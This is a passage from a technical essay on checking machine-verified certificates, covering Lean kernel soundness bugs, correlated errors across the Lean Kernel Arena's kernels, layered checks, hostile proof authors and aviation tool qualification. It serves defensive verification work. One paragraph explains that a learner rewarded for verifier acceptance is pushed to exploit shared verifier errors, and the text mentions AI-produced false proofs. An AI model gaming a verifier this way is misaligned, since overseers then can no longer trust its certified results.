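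If an attacker can find an invalid certificate that both checkers accept, it hardly matters how rare such certificates are. Even two rather unreliable checkers give complete protection together if no invalid certificate passes both.

The Collatz bug made it unusually likely that one proof could get past both kernels. If a kernel skips part of a proof, an attacker can write anything in that part, including an expression chosen to trigger a bug in another kernel. The Lean 4.32.2 notes recommend updating nanoda as well for this reason. Multiplying the two kernels' failure rates would have been meaningless, because a single expression was enough to exploit both bugs. The caching bug seems to have left attackers less freedom, since its exploits relied on a faulty recursor that nanoda rejected.

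AI models have made the search easier. People using AI found five of the seven bugs in the table. Hulin and Kumar found two, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the three August bugs, which were in the caching, the proposition test and the reference count. Brossard quotes de Moura's comment on the Collatz bug: "This is going to keep happening." According to the Lean project, all three August bugs needed a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people compiling their own code.

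A learner in training falls somewhere between random input and an adversary. Rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts pushes it toward exploiting the verifier's errors. If the checker plays no part in training, the reward doesn't specifically favor errors that the verifier and checker share, though the learner may still come across them. Once the checker's verdict also affects the reward, training pushes the learner toward those shared errors too.

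### How many independent kernels the Arena has

Many of the 36 entries in the Lean Kernel Arena are related. The official kernel appears as a release and a nightly build, kefir and pestka each have a second version compiled to WebAssembly, and tenet has versions in three programming languages. Grouping the entries by name stem gives 26 groups, and putting Lean4Lean in the official kernel's group reduces that to 25.

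Names are a crude guide to shared code, since a fork may have a new name and programs with similar names may have little code in common. Authors' descriptions of their checkers help in a few cases. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes nanoda as independent, with a different approach from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* states that sonanoda, an experimental checker from an earlier round, was forked from nanoda's library. kiota's description includes the words "Not a nanoda fork", which suggests that its author expected readers to wonder whether it was one.

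The nine entries that wrongly accepted invalid proofs give some direct evidence of shared errors. Together they made 29 wrong acceptances, on only 14 of the 97 invalid tests. The figures below are calculated from the published results.

| Invalid test | Entries that accepted it |
|---|---|
| rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested | 6 |
| nested-name-capture | 3 |
| nested-rec-hijack | 3 |
| nested-rec-rule-nfields | 3 |
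| rec-rule-proof-irrel | 3 |
| const-level-arity | 2 |
| inductive-undeclared-universe | 2 |
| Seven other tests | 1 each |

There were 29 coincidences, counting one each time a pair of entries accepted the same invalid proof. About 3.7 would be expected if each entry had made as many errors as it did, but on tests chosen at random. Excluding the two pairs whose names share a stem (the two metalean entries and the two nanoclo entries) leaves 23 coincidences, compared with about 3.4 expected. Shared ancestry visible from the names therefore explains only a small part of the excess.

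Differences in difficulty between tests explain more of the shared errors. Five of the invalid tests have "nested" in their names. At least one entry wrongly accepted each of them, and together they account for 16 of the 29 wrong acceptances. The official kernel's error in July also involved nested types. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern, in which a few inputs are hard for almost anyone who writes a kernel and many are easy.

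Using another programming language gives little protection on such inputs. The six entries that accepted rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested are written in Rust, C++, Fortran, Lean and Vow, a young language (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*). But checkers written in the same language can share runtime faults. Seven entries are written in Lean, so they probably depend on the same runtime as the two official builds. A fault like the reference-count overflow could then affect nine of the 36 at once, even if their authors had never seen one another's code.

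Comparing answers on the Arena's 30 corner cases, where either answer is acceptable, might reveal unrecognized relationships between checkers. The four entries whose names begin with "con-" agree on all 30, although one is written in Lean, one in assembly and two in Rust. They are also the only entries that accept one of the cases, which strongly suggests a common design. The Rust kernels nanoda and nanobruijn agree wherever both give an answer.

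The number of disagreements with the official kernel is a poor measure of a checker's independence. Of the 28 corner cases that the official release decides, nanoda answers five differently, Lean4Lean three, and the official nightly build seven. By this measure, the nightly build would look more independent of the official kernel than nanoda, even though it is just another version of the same program.

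The eleven entries with perfect scores don't rule out shared errors either, because all eleven could still have an error that the public tests don't cover. The Arena also counts any failure of nanoda as a rejection, so some of that program's 97 correct rejections could be crashes.

The number of useful second checks is therefore smaller than 36 and depends on the suspected error. For a fault in Lean's runtime, any kernel that doesn't run on it counts as independent. For a mistake in nested types, even kernels that share no code have tended to fail together. If an attacker designs a proof to fool two particular kernels, the other kernels in the Arena help only if the recipient runs one that the attacker didn't test against.

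## Combining the checks and resolving disagreements

None of these checks covers all six failure classes, so anyone relying on a certificate has to combine several. In the table, "can expose" means the check looks directly for that kind of error, though it may still miss one. "Sometimes" means it works only under certain conditions, and "cannot" means it would miss the error however carefully someone ran it. The human times are rough estimates because few studies record them.

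| Safeguard | Wrong statement | Assumed step | Encoding error | Solver error | Checker error | Execution gap | Computation | A person's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the statement and trying known instances | can expose | cannot | cannot | cannot | cannot | cannot | Almost none | Minutes to an hour |
| Mutating the program | can expose | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | cannot | One verifier run per mutation | Minutes per mutation |
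| Axiom listing and trusted reference | sometimes | can expose | cannot | cannot | cannot | cannot | Seconds to minutes | About an hour, mostly for the reference |
| Simulation and falsification | sometimes | sometimes | can expose | can expose | sometimes | sometimes | Minutes to hours | Hours to set up |
| Exact replay | cannot | sometimes | cannot | can expose | sometimes | cannot | About 4.7 times the solving time in Imandra | Minutes, or hours if it fails |
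| Second solver, same file | cannot | cannot | sometimes | can expose | sometimes | cannot | Similar to the first run | Minutes |
| Second solver, fresh encoding | sometimes | sometimes | can expose | can expose | sometimes | sometimes | Similar to the first run | Hours to days |
| Text export and several kernels | cannot | sometimes | cannot | sometimes | can expose | cannot | Seconds for a small proof | Under an hour |
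| Replay on the deployed code | sometimes | sometimes | can expose | can expose | sometimes | can expose | Milliseconds per input | Hours, mostly for diagnosis |

Mutation has so many "sometimes" entries because it reruns the whole chain. If the verifier still accepts a broken program, the specification may be weak, the proof may contain `assume(false)`, or the export script may ignore the part that changed. In case A, an engineer could set the torque cap to zero and export again. If the new file is identical to the old one, the script drops the cap.

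Running the system exposes an assumed step or a checker error only if the claim is false, because a true theorem with an incomplete proof causes no misbehaviour. It exposes a wrong statement only if the test checks the system against the original requirement. A simulation or a fresh encoding can reveal an execution gap if it models the machine's delays or arithmetic. A second solver may expose an encoding error, even on the same file, if it interprets an ambiguous format differently. A kernel can catch a solver's mistake only if the solver produced a proof that the kernel can check.

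### Case A: the pendulum

1. Review the specification, including the units, the region and the excluded ball around the balance point.
2. Try to falsify it. Attack the inequalities and simulate the closed loop, using the torque limit from the motor's data sheet and not from the exported file.
3. Replay the solver's result in exact arithmetic. In case A the solver returned only UNSAT, so there is nothing to replay yet. If both networks use ReLUs, an engineer can solve the problem again with a tool that records multipliers.
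4. Have a second engineer encode the problem afresh and run a different solver. If that solver records its multipliers, she can replay them and complete steps 3 and 4 together.
5. Run the near misses from step 2 on the deployed controller, with its real number format, sensor delay and update rate.

Falsification comes before exact replay because it takes less time and can make the replay unnecessary. Suppose the solver took three hours. At the replay-to-solving ratio measured in Imandra, exact replay would take about 14 more hours, and if the export script had dropped the torque cap, the replay would confirm the wrong formula. A gradient search might find the bad state in minutes.

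After a repair, checking restarts from the earliest check that depends on what changed. Correcting an export script requires a new solver run and a new replay, but the specification review remains valid. Retraining the network requires repeating every check except the specification review.

### Case B: the Lean theorem

The first attempt fails the statement review within minutes, because the theorem allows a drop from 100 to 0 when d = 5. The code is also wrong because it limits rises but not drops. The engineer changes it to `max (prev - d) (min req (prev + d))`, which gives 95 in that example. Her reference file states the limit in both directions, and the model then writes a new proof.

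Next, the axiom audit checks both files for `sorry`, and the proof goes back if it uses any axiom outside the standard three. The engineer then exports the proof and runs several kernels on it. According to Reservoir, Comparator can now run nanoda as well as the official kernel, but the user has to install nanoda and set `enable_nanoda` to true. The guarantee then holds if at least one of the two kernels is correct. The Lean Language Reference still describes Comparator as using only the official kernel.

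Finally, because the kernels can't check the compiled code, she searches the source for `implemented_by` and `extern`, which can make the program run a different function, and calls the compiled `step 100 0 5`.

Large proof libraries run fewer automatic checks than this. In the thread *What are all the checks in Mathlib* (Rute, 2025), Yury Kudryashov said that Mathlib relied on Lean's own warning for `sorry`, did not check for extra axioms and had no reference statements to compare against. Human reviewers would reject a contribution that declared an axiom. He said this worked well as long as nobody deliberately tried to fool them. Rute thought some of DeepSeek's false proofs would have passed Mathlib's automated checks under Lean 4.9.0. Kevin Buzzard disagreed, because those checks reject a file if a tactic leaves a message in it, as `apply?` does.

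The Equational Theories project, which worked out which simple algebraic laws imply which others, listed the axioms behind its tagged results. But Andrés Goens explained in another thread, *Checks for correctness* (Rute, 2025), that one step still had to be trusted. The project had explicit Lean proofs of 10,657 implications and refutations of 586,925 others, and an unverified program chained these together to work out what else followed. A project that combines thousands of good certificates therefore also has to check the program that combines them.

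### Stopping, and hostile authors

The engineer can stop as soon as someone confirms a violation that the certificate rules out, or finds that the statement is wrong. Otherwise, the engineer can stop when the certificate has passed at least one check marked "can expose" for each failure class that applies, and every disagreement has been explained. Case B has no separate solver file, so encoding and solver errors hardly arise. In case A, nothing in the plan directly tests the exact checker. The engineer can use a checker with a soundness proof, and should also give it a few invalid certificates to see whether it rejects them.

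This rule is too weak if the author may be hostile. The Language Reference classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, yet says Comparator should be necessary only in high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. Since Comparator needs few resources to check a small proof, it makes sense to run it on any AI-written proof that matters.

For a hostile Lean proof, the recipient should follow the sandboxed procedure for untrusted proofs and also

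- run Comparator from an unprivileged account;
- use the launch command on Comparator's page, which works around a weakness in the sandbox program that Linux 7.1 is due to fix;
- update every kernel, then add one that the author is unlikely to have tested against.

A hostile author can choose a neural controller's weights to hide a fault from random tests. Sampling bounds then offer little reassurance, because the fault may occupy a tiny region that the author knows how to reach. The recipient needs a proven bound on rounding error, like the one Murray added to his certifier, and has to run the network with every library, processor and batch size that the deployed system will use.

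### Working through a disagreement

Suppose one tool accepts a certificate and another doesn't. Updating either tool too early can destroy the evidence.

1. Copy the certificate, the exact file each tool read, both programs, their settings and their full output. Record a cryptographic hash of every file.
2. Find out why the rejecting tool stopped. A script may report a crash as a rejection, as the Arena does for nanoda.
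3. Run both tools again, on the original machine and on another one. Before version 4.33.0, Lean's kernel could report "deep recursion" on one machine and accept the same proof on another, because the limit depended on the size of the stack. According to the notes for that version, Lean now uses a fixed setting that the user can raise.
4. Confirm that both tools answered the same question and that their versions match the file. Lean4Lean checks Lean's basic definitions against the ones it expects, so its answer depends on the version of Lean it was built with, according to its Lean Kernel Arena page.
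5. Shrink the case by deleting one lemma, constraint or layer at a time, and keep each deletion that preserves the disagreement.
6. Diagnose the smallest case that remains.

Shrinking can also make a real bug disappear. Lean's kernel compares some expressions by their hashes, which are short numbers computed from them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes a false proof that the affected kernels rejected once two hashes no longer matched, so even a renaming might hide the bug. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* describes similar padding in the published exploit of July's kernel bug. If the disagreement vanishes during shrinking, the investigator can return to the last version that showed it.

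| What the smallest case shows | Diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed violation, or a proof of False | Unsound acceptance | Withdraw the certificate and look for others that the same fault could affect |
| A valid proof that one tool cannot follow | Incompleteness | Record that this tool did not confirm it, and try another |
| A true claim with a bad step or multiplier in its proof | Defective proof | Repair the proof and check it again |
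| A margin so small that both answers are allowed | Tolerance difference | State the margin the system needs and ask both tools again |
| A crash or timeout | No verdict | Allow more time or memory, or record "not re-checked" |

Marabou's rejected leaves were defective proofs of true results. A checker can also reject a valid proof because the checker is incomplete. In the November Arena results, for example, Lean4Lean rejects the valid 1.5-gigabyte file "navier-stokes-euler", which the official kernel and 26 other entries accept.

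A bug that makes a checker reject a valid certificate can also make it accept an invalid one. The Lean Kernel Arena has a pair of tests about base-2 logarithms, one valid and one invalid. The checker tenet-jvm rejects the valid file and accepts the invalid one, and these are its only wrong answers on the scored tests. The same bug probably causes both, so it's worth finding the cause of a wrong rejection.

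Counting votes doesn't settle a disagreement. One violation that anyone can reproduce outweighs any number of tools that answered UNSAT.

When checks disagree, the person who wants to use the certificate should be responsible for getting an explanation and should not use the certificate without one. The explanation should include the faulty step and a prediction of what will happen once it is fixed. Someone who wrote neither the certificate nor the suspect tool should then test that prediction on the original case. If the dispute is about what the requirement means, the people who set it have to decide, as happened with IronFleet's duplicate requests. If nobody can explain the disagreement, the prospective user should treat it as an unsound acceptance.

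### Re-checking after a patch

An accepted certificate needs another check if a patched bug could have made the tool accept something false, an affected version processed the certificate, and no unaffected check covers the same step. A patch that only makes a tool faster or lets it accept more valid proofs gives no reason to doubt old results.

The notes for Lean 4.33.0 make this decision easier by describing twelve kernel-related changes individually. Five of them fix soundness bugs, and only two of those bugs affect Comparator users. A team that relied on an ordinary build of a stranger's proof should re-check it for all five. A team that used Comparator only needs to consider those two, and may already be covered if it also ran an unaffected version of nanoda.

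A patch's date is a poor guide to how long the problem has existed. The official kernel had accepted the false proof in "proj-of-stuck-prop" since at least version 4.28.0, but the fixes came only in August 2026. The compiler fault that Trail of Bits reported affects only proofs that use compiled evaluation. A team that saved its axiom listings can find those proofs with a text search.

Re-checking everything in Lean often takes less time than deciding what to leave out. The official kernel can re-check even Mathlib in about half an hour. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, that run needs 9.9 gigabytes of memory, or 5.9 with nanoda. In case A, the team can re-check saved multipliers just by replaying them, but if it saved only the word UNSAT, it has to solve the problem again.

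A patched checker should be tested on known good and bad proofs before anyone relies on it. The Arena's 8.4-megabyte download contains 140 valid and 97 invalid tests. According to the Arena, results are comparable only within a round, because the tests, checkers and Lean version all change between rounds.

A re-check can fail even when the proof is valid. Lean 4.34.0 capped the size of the numbers its kernel computes, so a valid proof with very large numbers may now fail until the user raises the limit. That release also renamed a function that many replay tools use, which may cause those tools to fail. Such failures should go through the disagreement procedure before anyone withdraws a certificate.

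The archive should contain

- the original requirement, the formal statement and the reference file;
- the program or network, the export script and the file that the solver read;
- the certificate itself, with any multipliers, proof tree or invariant;
- for Lean, the source and the exported text as well as the compiled files;
- every tool's version, settings and output, and the axiom listing;
- the inputs, random seeds and hardware details from tests;
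- every past disagreement and its explanation.

### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation has formal rules for deciding when to trust a verification tool. DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and DO-330 is its companion for software tools. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, lists both. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the underlying idea from DO-178C, that a tool should provide at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

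Tool qualification requirements depend on what a tool error could do and on the software's level, from A for the most critical to D. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains the five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
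| It could miss an error, and the team uses its result to reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error, but replaces only the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verifier would therefore face stricter requirements on level A software if the team used its proofs to justify skipping other tests. At TQL-5, the user has to

- write down what the tool must do;
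- install it in the environment where the team will use it;
- test it there against those requirements;
- confirm that the requirements justify the credit the team claims;
- analyse the tool's known problems and archive the evidence.

None of this requires data from the tool's developer. TQL-4 also requires a description of all the tool's functions, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches that description.

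A tool's qualification applies only to a specific system. A new project can reuse it without changes only if the tool's version, data, requirements and environment are the same and the project doesn't need a stricter level. If the tool changes, someone has to analyse which of its tests to repeat.

DO-330 also discusses using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. This suits certificates because a small checker should be easier to qualify than a large solver. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues describe two case studies with Kind 2, a tool that checks models of software, in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*. In one, they prepared a qualification package for Kind 2. In the other, Kind 2 produced proof certificates for a separate checker, so that only the checker would need qualification. They found this feasible. However, NASA's *Qualification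 of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the work on Kind 2 as a simulated qualification, so the work does not show that a regulator would accept the approach for a real aircraft.

If two tools check each other, the team has to guard against errors they share. In *Dissimilar tools*, Pothon (2015) argues that the tools must not share libraries, and that even two tools written in the same language might not qualify as dissimilar, because they rely on the same compiler or interpreter. This is his own view, as an industry forum could not reach a consensus. Two Lean kernels written in Lean would probably fail his test. The official kernel, written in C++, and nanoda, written in Rust, would do better, but both accepted the Collatz proof.
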